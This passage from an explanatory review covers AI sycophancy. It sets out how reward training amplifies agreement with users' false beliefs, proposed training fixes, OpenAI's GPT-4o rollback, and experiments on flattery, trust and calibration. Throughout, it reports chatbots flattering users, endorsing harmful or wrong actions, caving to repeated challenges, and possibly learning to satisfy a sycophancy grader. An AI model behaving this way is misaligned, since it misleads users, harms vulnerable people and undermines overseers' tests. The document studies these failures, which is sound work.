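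new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here exp is the exponential function, Z is the rescaling factor, and β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards reward. At β = 0 the model is unchanged, and as β grows, answers with high rewards increasingly replace the others.

In an invented example, a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it the other 70%. Agreement earns a reward of 1, correction earns 0.5, and β is 2. Agreement then has a weight of 0.30 × exp(2 × 1), about 2.22, and correction has a weight of 0.70 × exp(2 × 0.5), about 1.90. The trained model therefore agrees about 54% of the time (2.22 out of 4.12), though it has lost no knowledge of the facts.

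Pushing harder on the same rewards makes agreement more common still:

| β | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 96% |

The effect also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it agreed only 2% of the time, the same rewards at β = 2 would raise agreement to about 5%. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the increase contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the original rate of agreement, so training changes the rate little if the original model almost always or almost never agreed.

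Answers of the same kind vary in reward, and under strong training pressure a few very high scores can make that kind of answer more common even if its average reward is lower. Suppose that corrections still receive 0.5, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers receive 0.4 and the remaining one receives 3. Agreement now receives less than correction on average, and weak training pressure (β = 0.2) makes it slightly rarer. But at β = 2, agreement rises from 30% to about 50%, because the probability of the high-scoring answer is multiplied by about 400 before all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. A developer who compared only the average rewards would have expected agreement to fall.

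### How raters' preferences become rewards

The half-point advantage for agreement in the first example needs only a modest bias among raters. Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that raters prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between the two rewards:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

If raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction in 62% of comparisons, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score agreement 0.5 points higher, and training at β = 2 will raise the rate of agreement from 30% to 54%.

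When there are many agreeing and many correcting answers, the average reward gap between them depends on the log-odds of the raters' choices, log(P / (1 − P)), averaged over pairs with one answer of each kind. Here P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Raters can favour agreement in most pairs without biasing the reward towards it, because a strong preference for correction in a few pairs can outweigh a mild preference for agreement in many. If raters prefer the agreeing answer by 55 to 45 in nine pairs and the correcting answer by 95 to 5 in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and the reward favours correction.

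Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An agreeing answer can feel more supportive even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief, or the rater may share the belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. The second is more likely when people rate answers to their own prompts, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent people do. If they are right, this would help explain the GPT-4o update's sycophancy, because the person who presses thumbs-up in ChatGPT is normally the person who asked the question.

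Collecting a balance of opinions wouldn't remove this bias, because raters can favour agreement with users on both sides of a dispute. The reward model then learns to reward agreement whatever the user believes.

A biased signal may do little harm while a better one outweighs it. In another example with invented numbers, a primary signal scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, and a thumbs signal scores agreement 1 higher than corrections. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, corrections score 0.35 higher overall, and training at β = 2 reduces agreement from 30% to about 18%. If its weight falls to 60%, agreement scores 0.1 higher overall, and the same training raises it from 30% to 34%, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI published no weights, but it described this sort of shift when it wrote that the update had weakened its primary signal.

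Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from tests such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it where the reward favoured correction.

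The direction of the effect therefore matches the theory, and on most of these prompts optimising for reward would make a model more truthful. The size of the effect in a commercial chatbot is harder to predict, because the theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation. The experiment also used instructions to produce the two kinds of answer, so those answers may not resemble what a model writes without such instructions.

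### Training remedies

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over corrections. If the result is negative, no penalty is necessary. In the first example it is ½ × log(exp(2) / exp(1)), or 0.5. Agreement then earns 0.5, the same as correction, and the trained model agrees 30% of the time, as before. They prove that of all the policies that avoid an increase, this one stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so the model should keep most of the other benefits of training. It also keeps the 30%.

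Shapira and colleagues have not yet trained a model this way. A developer would need a detector that recognises agreement, including agreement that a model conveys only by omission. The developer would also have to know which of users' beliefs are false, or the penalty would teach the model to contradict people who are right. And a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The idea does have some practical support. Shapira and colleagues cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and got less sycophantic results when they selected the highest-scoring of several answers.

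*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need known correct answers. It adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Prelec proposed in 2004 for eliciting honest answers when nobody can check them. A model answers the same true-or-false question many times, with a user's opinion included in the prompt. Each time, it also predicts what percentage of its answers will be "true". An answer gets a bonus if it is more common than predicted. If 60% of the answers are "true" and every prediction was 45%, each "true" scores log(0.60 / 0.45), about 0.29, and each "false" scores log(0.40 / 0.55), about −0.32. Giving in to the user therefore gets no bonus if the predictions already accounted for it. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

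On their true-or-false test, the model flipped its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Two methods that use correct answers did about equally well with much less computing. One, from Wei and colleagues (2023), trains on artificial examples in which the user's opinion is unrelated to the right answer. The other, from Chen and colleagues (2024), retrains only the parts of a model that seem responsible for sycophancy, because broader retraining tends to damage other abilities.

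The truth serum rewards a model for sticking to its beliefs, even if they are wrong. It also requires questions with a fixed set of answers, so it would miss much of what the April model did, such as encouraging an impulsive decision.

Some remedies for sycophancy don't require changing the model. Mytsyk and colleagues report that Dubois and colleagues (2026) reduced sycophancy more by rewording users' assertions as neutral questions than by telling the model not to be sycophantic. Users can try this themselves by asking "Is this plan sound?" instead of "This plan is sound, isn't it?"

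### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception or personality, even when A/B test results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an extra test phase for volunteers. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testers' opinions and announce even subtle updates, since it had thought the April update would be too minor to mention.

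OpenAI also changed its training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that for GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company scored answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use and made the score part of the reward. This has the same purpose as the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, though OpenAI gave no formula. The company also acknowledged that system prompts, its stopgap in April, affect a model less than training does, which is consistent with the Oxford researchers' findings on warmth.

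| Model | Sycophancy score on OpenAI's offline test (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements, and the comparison was with the latest GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn. But OpenAI gave no absolute rate for real conversations, so sycophancy among free users could have fallen from 30% of answers to about 9%, or from 3% to about 1%. OpenAI also didn't say whether the offline test used the same grader as the training. If it did, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid what that grader detects, much as the April model had learned to get thumbs-up ratings.

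OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again in October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts on how it responds to people in distress. OpenAI reported that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. OpenAI has also broadened its testing. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, December 2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing (deliberately stress-testing a model for bad behaviour).

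OpenAI's written rules have changed less. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing that autumn's revision in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, gave sycophancy its own heading but judged the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The similarity is a minor concern, because the old rules already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI had not tested whether the model followed them.

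### Protests over a warmer model

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many paying customers objected that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. When OpenAI (2026) announced a second retirement, it said that some of these customers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". By then, OpenAI had worked on the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and OpenAI permanently removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

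With so many users, even 0.1% is a lot of people. Small (2026) reported that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband. The #keep4o movement called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Others tried to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was facing several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o, and Small noted that critics considered the model dangerously sycophantic towards vulnerable people.

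The protesters wanted GPT-4o back, though not the April update, which had lasted only a few days. The version they wanted had scored nearly three times as high on OpenAI's sycophancy test as the fast GPT-5 model that replaced it. A petition is not enough to tell whether they missed its warmth, its help with creative work, its familiarity or its tendency to agree with them. Users had complained in April that ChatGPT flattered them too much, and in August that it had become less warm. OpenAI has since tried to make it warm without being flattering, which the Oxford experiment suggests is possible but difficult.

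### Sycophancy results for newer models

Anthropic has reported improvements of a similar size. Its Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a research note that checks developers' announcements. The scores came from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, in which one AI model converses with the model under test and another grades the conversation. Nobody can rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's from these figures, because each company chose its own test and compared its new models with its own old ones. Both companies have since released several newer models.

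OpenAI's more recent system cards give sycophancy less prominence. The safety chapter of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, has a heading for simulated mental-health conversations but none for sycophancy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has headings for hallucination, deceptive interactions with users and behaviour in realistic work environments, but none for sycophancy in its chapters on safety, health and alignment. OpenAI may measure sycophancy under one of these headings or test for it privately. But OpenAI made ChatGPT's personality warmer after it published the GPT-5 scores. Running the 2025 test on the newer models would show whether sycophancy returned when the personality became warmer.

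Some outside evidence is less encouraging than the companies' figures. Stanford researchers tracked the known weaknesses of language models, Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. Three weaknesses grew, including the tendency to agree with users. This need not contradict the results from OpenAI and Anthropic, which each compared particular models on their own test, but it is a reason not to assume that sycophancy will fade as models improve.

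Users disagree as well. Some complained in 2026 that ChatGPT's flattery was as bad as ever, but TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes five attempts to draw it out and reaches a different view. Five informal trials cannot settle the matter, particularly since ChatGPT's memory and tone settings may have made it behave differently for the reporter than for the users who complained.

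## The Stanford experiments on flattering advice

At Stanford, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether flattery makes people trust a chatbot more, which the complaints and protests over GPT-4o do not show. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports three experiments with 2,405 people and finds that it does, at least when the alternative is a chatbot that tells people they are in the wrong.

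The experiments examined social sycophancy, which means affirming a user's actions, views or self-image more than the merits support. It is harder to detect than agreement with a factual error, because nobody can look up whether a user was right to walk out of a family dinner. A model can also flatter someone while contradicting them. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it disagrees with the user but still tells them what they hoped to hear.

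### Eleven models compared with human advisers

The researchers first measured how often chatbots endorse what users have done or plan to do. They gave three sets of prompts to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

| Prompts | Number | Average rate at which models endorsed the action |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | About 87%, against 39% for human advisers |
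| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51%, against 0% for humans |
| Statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | 6,560 | 47% |

In one of the Reddit posts, someone who couldn't find a bin in a park left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. Reddit users replied that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

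The paper's headline result is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported this as a chatbot being 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm someone's view, but the figure is a difference in percentage points. The paper's chart for the advice questions labels each model with its distance from the human rate of 39%, and The Decoder gives the range as 38 to 55 points. The average distance was 48 points. A relative increase of 48% would have meant a rate of 58%, but the models' rate was about 87%, more than twice the human rate. The 49 is probably the average of the results for the three sets, which were 48, 51 and 47.

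The 87% rate also leaves out answers that took no clear side. In an earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that GPT-4o sorted the answers to the first and third sets into four kinds: those that explicitly endorsed the action, explicitly did not endorse it, endorsed it only by implication, or were neutral. Human annotators could reliably tell the first two kinds apart but not the last two, so the researchers counted only explicit answers. For a typical model, that left about 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. When they instead counted explicit endorsements as a share of all answers, two of the 11 models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, endorsed users less often than humans did, while the other nine still endorsed them more often.

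### Three experiments on personal conflicts

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit. Reddit users had judged the person whose role the participant took to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Half the participants read GPT-4o's flattering answer, and half read a version rewritten to agree with the Reddit users. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and rated how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, such as by apologising or changing their behaviour.

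In the third experiment, which was closer to ordinary use, participants discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had two versions, both GPT-4o with different system prompts. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Unmodified commercial models given the same conversations endorsed the user about as often as the flattering version did.

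The table shows how much the flattering answers changed the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, compared with the disapproving ones.

| | Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like wording | Imagined dispute, adviser labelled as human or AI | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

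The effects were smallest for real conflicts, as expected, since people have usually made up their minds about their own quarrels and know details they did not tell the chatbot. But a full point on a seven-point scale is a large change for one conversation. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

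One possible reason is that the flattering chatbot seldom brought up the other person's point of view. It did so in fewer than 10% of its messages, according to the 2025 version of Cheng and colleagues' paper. A friend who takes someone's side in an argument may still ask how the other person saw it.

### Trust in performance and moral trust

Cheng and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure two kinds of trust, each scored from 0 to 7. Performance trust is the belief that a system is capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous. Moral trust is the belief that it is truthful, considerate and genuine, and that it has integrity and goodwill. The two kinds correspond roughly to competence and warmth.

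In the live chat, flattery raised performance trust by 0.43 points (8%) and moral trust by 0.45 points (9%). Participants also rated the flattering chatbot's answers as better and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. The rise in performance trust is more surprising. The system prompt had fixed the flattering chatbot's verdict before the participant typed anything, so it was no more meticulous than the other chatbot, but participants thought it was.

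These increases are modest, less than half the size of the effect on feeling in the right. They are also increases in reported trust, which may not match how much the advice influences people. In the experiment with labelled advisers, participants who believed that a human had written the answer reported 1.09 points more moral trust and 0.56 points more performance trust than those who believed that an AI had written it. But flattery shifted both groups' judgement of the dispute about equally. Everett and colleagues describe a similar pattern in research on moral advice, where people rated the AI lower when asked about it but still followed its advice.

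Some participants praised the flattering chatbot for being objective. Participants mentioned objectivity or fairness in 7% of their written comments about it and 8% of those about the disapproving one, a difference too small to be meaningful. In the experiment with labelled advisers, flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports a similar error in conversations about politics, where users saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. People seem to judge an adviser's neutrality partly by how closely its opinion matches their own.

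Friendly wording did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but it did change how flattery affected moral trust. In the regression, flattery appears to have raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the answer was machine-like and by almost nothing when it was friendly. The estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval reaches zero. If it is right, people trusted a friendly adviser's integrity and goodwill nearly as much when it told them they were wrong as when it told them they were right.

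### Reddit as a standard of right and wrong

Flattery misled people only if they were in the wrong, and for the imagined disputes the evidence that they were is a vote on Reddit. The people who vote on such posts are not representative of the public, and they hear only one side. The researchers took the verdict from the top comment, and a blunt comment may attract more votes than a careful one. The human answers to the advice questions also came largely from top-rated Reddit replies, with a few from newspaper columnists, so the human rate of 39% may be lower than a friend's would be. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that the results held when paid online raters made the judgements instead, though these raters also heard only one side.

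Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a test that depends much less on Reddit's judgement. It presents each of 1,591 conflicts twice, once as told by each party. A model that clears the narrator both times is probably siding with whoever is speaking. GPT-5.4-mini did this in 25% of conflicts with no special instructions, 19% when told to put accuracy first, and 63% when told to flatter strongly. Some conflicts are nobody's fault, so clearing both narrators is not always a mistake, but only the instructions differed between the three conditions. Earlier models may have been worse, since *When the market asks no price* cites a figure of 48% from the benchmark that introduced the test.

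In the live chat, a verdict fixed in advance shifted participants' judgements of their conflicts, and they trusted the chatbot more when the verdict favoured them. The experiment cannot show that flattery made their judgements less accurate, because neither Reddit users nor anyone else had judged who was right. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations in which either party might have a case, so some participants were presumably right, and the flattering chatbot gave them the correct answer.

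### The accuracy-approval gap

Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that always approved with one that always disapproved, and few people would want either. Naveed and Fain made a more realistic comparison. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One set, which put accuracy first, told it to judge claims on their merits, hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it, stay respectful, and not disagree for the sake of it.

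| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions (MMLU-Pro) | Accuracy after repeated challenges (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 53% | 81.9% |
| Default, with no special instructions | 54% | 59.6% |
| Mildly flattering | 54% | 44.7% |
| Strongly flattering | 54% | 8.7% |

All four versions knew about the same amount, but they responded very differently when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. Even the default version tended to agree with users. On one set of survey questions with two possible answers, it chose the one that matched the user's stated view 72% of the time.

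Naveed and Fain then had 200 people use one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Participants' trust ratings, on a five-point scale, averaged 3.73 for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the default. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. People liked the version that best kept to correct answers the least, a result Naveed and Fain call the accuracy-approval gap.

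People did not trust the two flattering versions more than the default, which had the highest average trust of the four. The study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small difference, but it found no sign that more flattery would have increased trust.

The gap is easy to overstate because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but trust in conversations about policy, where there was no correct answer. Participants never saw the accuracy-first version resist a false claim, so they did not knowingly choose a less accurate assistant. They did see the accuracy-first version argue with them, and their confidence in their opinion fell in 14% of those discussions, compared with 4% with the default. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone along with how much it agreed, so people may have disliked the manner of the disagreement more than the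 disagreement itself.

In a separate experiment, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions. On this simple task, the quality of the final emails did not differ measurably between versions, so the version people trusted less did not help them more.

### How much validation earns trust

Yu and Rau (2026) found in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* that the most flattering answers did not earn the most trust. They showed 1,003 people conflicts at work or in private life, followed by answers at one of five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. An affirmative answer gave polite, limited support, while a hyper-sycophantic one glorified the user's point of view.

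Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical level to the neutral or affirmative one, then fell as the praise grew stronger. The fall was clearest for conflicts at work. Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern and peaked at the affirmative level, except in personal relationships, where the most extreme answers seemed warmer again. This may be because people who have been hurt welcome an ally even if the support is excessive.

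The exact position of the peak is uncertain. Participants read prepared answers to other people's problems, and most rated several, so an effusive answer would have stood out. They also had to say whether each assistant was "siding with me just to please me", which may have made them suspicious. People chatting about their own lives aren't asked this. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a review of theory on AI sycophancy, gives another reason for doubt. It cites earlier research in which flattery from a computer improved people's opinion of it even when they knew the flattery was insincere.

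Compliments may make users more suspicious than agreement does. Sun and Wang tested the two separately in conversations about self-driving cars. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes how users became sceptical of a chatbot that both adopted their opinion and complimented them, but grew more trusting of one that adopted their opinion without compliments. This is bad for users because compliments are the easiest part of sycophancy to notice. A developer that removed the compliments but kept the agreement would make its chatbot seem more trustworthy without making it more reliable.

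The best evidence on whether users want extra flattery comes from a much larger study, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,510 people made decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest savings. After some decisions, participants could choose to keep the same chatbot for a later decision. They rated a more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, but all three go against the idea that users want ever more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best.

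### Flattery and people's decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann also criticise the Stanford design because it compares a flattering AI with a disapproving one, so it cannot show what effect either has compared with no AI. In their own experiment, participants said which way they were leaning and then made a decision, with only some talking to a chatbot in between. In a separate survey of 249 researchers, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people with opposite leanings further apart.

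The chatbot brought them closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation, even though 62% of the considerations it raised supported whatever the user was leaning towards. The other 38% apparently included points that people had not thought of. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and it no longer helped, with people deciding much as they would have with no chatbot.

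Conlon and Schwardmann explain this by supposing that users expect some flattery and allow for it. A user might have learned, for example, that about six in ten of a chatbot's arguments will favour her plan, whatever the plan is. She then learns nothing from six favourable arguments and takes five as a mild warning. If an update raises the usual number to eight, she will take eight as strong support until she notices the change. On this account, steady flattery does less harm than a sudden increase, and experienced users should be better protected. People who used AI at least weekly did benefit more.

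This is reassuring about money and investments but less so about quarrels. None of the 30 decisions required people to judge whether they had wronged someone they knew, and flattery about oneself is harder to discount. The flattering chatbot in the Stanford live chat was also more one-sided than the ordinary chatbot here, because it rarely mentioned the other person's perspective.

### Three weeks of flattering advice

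A single conversation cannot show whether people tire of flattery. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The team included researchers from the Oxford warmth experiment and the Stanford study. Some participants had no chatbot. The rest discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o tends to flatter by default, the researchers made the neutral version by running each answer through the model a second time to remove validating language.

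People who used the flattering chatbot felt more understood by it as the weeks went on, although it remembered nothing between sessions. They found it more helpful than the other groups found theirs and were more inclined to act on its advice. By the end, they were nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. This difference in willingness was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale.

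The flattering version also affected how people saw their other relationships. Participants who used it rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent as much time with other people. Participants in the neutral group felt more understood by people than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 in the flattering group. These effects are small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether they would grow or fade.

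In another experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that its advice was objective. Many users apparently choose a chatbot as much for company as for advice, so a high rating does not necessarily mean they think its advice is correct.

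The comparison with a neutral chatbot also suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues attribute to flattery may have come from disapproval, which made people reconsider. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. Over the three weeks, users of the flattering version were more certain of their views than users of the challenging version, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one.

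### Whether flattery earns trust or disagreement costs it

The same ambiguity affects trust. Cheng and colleagues measured the difference in trust between approval and disapproval, which has two parts:

approval − disapproval = (approval − neutral) + (neutral − disapproval)

The difference in trust between flattering and disagreeing advice combines the trust gained by flattering people and the trust lost by disagreeing with them. The Stanford experiments had no neutral version because participants often took neutral answers as approval, so they could not measure the two effects separately.

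There is good evidence for the second part. Yu and Rau's participants trusted critical answers less than neutral ones, and Naveed and Fain's participants had less trust in the assistant that argued with them than in the default one. But the default assistant was flattering, so Naveed and Fain's result probably reflects both parts.

The evidence for the first part is weaker. Sun and Wang found that quiet agreement gained trust, and the three-week study found that people were more inclined to act on flattering advice than on neutral advice, which is close to reliance. But Ibrahim and colleagues did not report trust itself, and in Yu and Rau's experiment trust fell once validation became strong. Neither Naveed and Fain nor Conlon and Schwardmann found any gain from flattery above the level of today's chatbots.

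Most likely, disagreement lowers trust, moderate agreement raises it somewhat, and more flattery than chatbots already give either has no effect or lowers it slightly. An experiment could measure the size of each effect by comparing people's trust in disapproving, neutral and flattering chatbots during live conversations about their own problems. If those problems had known answers, the researchers could also tell when trust was misplaced.

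This changes the commercial problem that Cheng and colleagues describe. They argue that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy because users prefer it, and they want regulators to require tests for it before a model's release. They seem right about the flattery that already exists, since a company that made its chatbot more candid could expect lower ratings. But users' preferences give less reason to fear that flattery will keep growing. When Conlon and Schwardmann put their opening questions to 102 other models, every model favoured the user's leaning, though the researchers found no upward trend since 2024.

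A company could still lose less trust if its assistant disagreed in a friendly way. In the Stanford experiment with friendly and machine-like wording, people seem to have kept most of their moral trust in friendly answers that told them they were wrong. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant had instructions to be respectful, but not to be warm.

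## How confidence, length and citations signal competence

Flattery made the chatbot in the Stanford live chat seem more capable, but someone who asks a chatbot about tax law or a drug dose has more direct signs of competence, such as how certain the answer sounds, how detailed it is and whether it lists sources. A language model also assigns a probability to its answer, which users rarely see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well people could judge a model's accuracy without that probability. Participants generally overestimated the model's accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, while the model's probabilities separated the two fairly well.

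### Internal confidence and users' estimates

A language model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescaled them to add up to 1, and used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. The trivia questions had no fixed options, so the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

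One study tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o on questions from TriviaQA. In total, 301 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the probabilities the model had assigned to its answers.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants then chose an answer themselves. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging the model's answers than the others were. Most participants therefore had little basis for judging an answer except how the explanation read.

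### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

To measure how well the users' and the model's confidence was calibrated, the researchers sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = sum over all groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence in the group − share of the group that is right|

A perfect score is 0. But someone who knows that a model is right 55% of the time, and says "55%" about every answer, also scores 0 without any idea which answers are right. The researchers therefore added a second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

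Each gap compares the users with the model:

calibration gap = users' ECE − model's ECE

discrimination gap = model's AUC − users' AUC

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 58 right. The table shows how confident a user and the model are in these answers.

| | Confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 90% | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| User | 70% | 40 | 22 (55%) |
| Model | 80% | 50 | 41 (82%) |
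| Model | 35% | 50 | 17 (34%) |

The user's ECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.24, and the model's is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.015. The calibration gap is 0.225. The user's AUC is about 0.525 and the model's is about 0.746, so the discrimination gap is about 0.22.

The real discrimination gaps were nearly as large:

| Model | Model's AUC | Users' AUC | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
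| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

Users' calibration error was also much higher than the model's in all three cases, and was about 0.29 with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were somewhat overconfident, but users were more overconfident.

Part of the calibration gap may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them so that the model's confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Participants who relied on a chatbot's everyday accuracy could easily have guessed too high. This does not explain the discrimination gap, because the AUC depends only on which answers people trusted more, and guessing uniformly too high does not change it.

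A model's internal confidence also differs from the confidence it states when asked. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which people and four language models predicted how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and a game like Pictionary. Both tended to overestimate their performance, and the models did not seem to recognize their mistakes. A chatbot's answer to "How sure are you?" is therefore a poor substitute for its internal probabilities, which most chatbots do not display.

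Expected calibration error (ECE) and area under the curve (AUC) suit questions with a single right answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that calibration should become a main target of evaluation, but that the usual measures miss failures in agents, which repeatedly decide whether to act, gather more evidence, check a result or ask for help. An agent that never asks for help may be badly calibrated even if it doesn't state its confidence as a percentage.

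### Longer explanations

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how certain an explanation sounded and how long it was. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34. A third kind gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about nine words.

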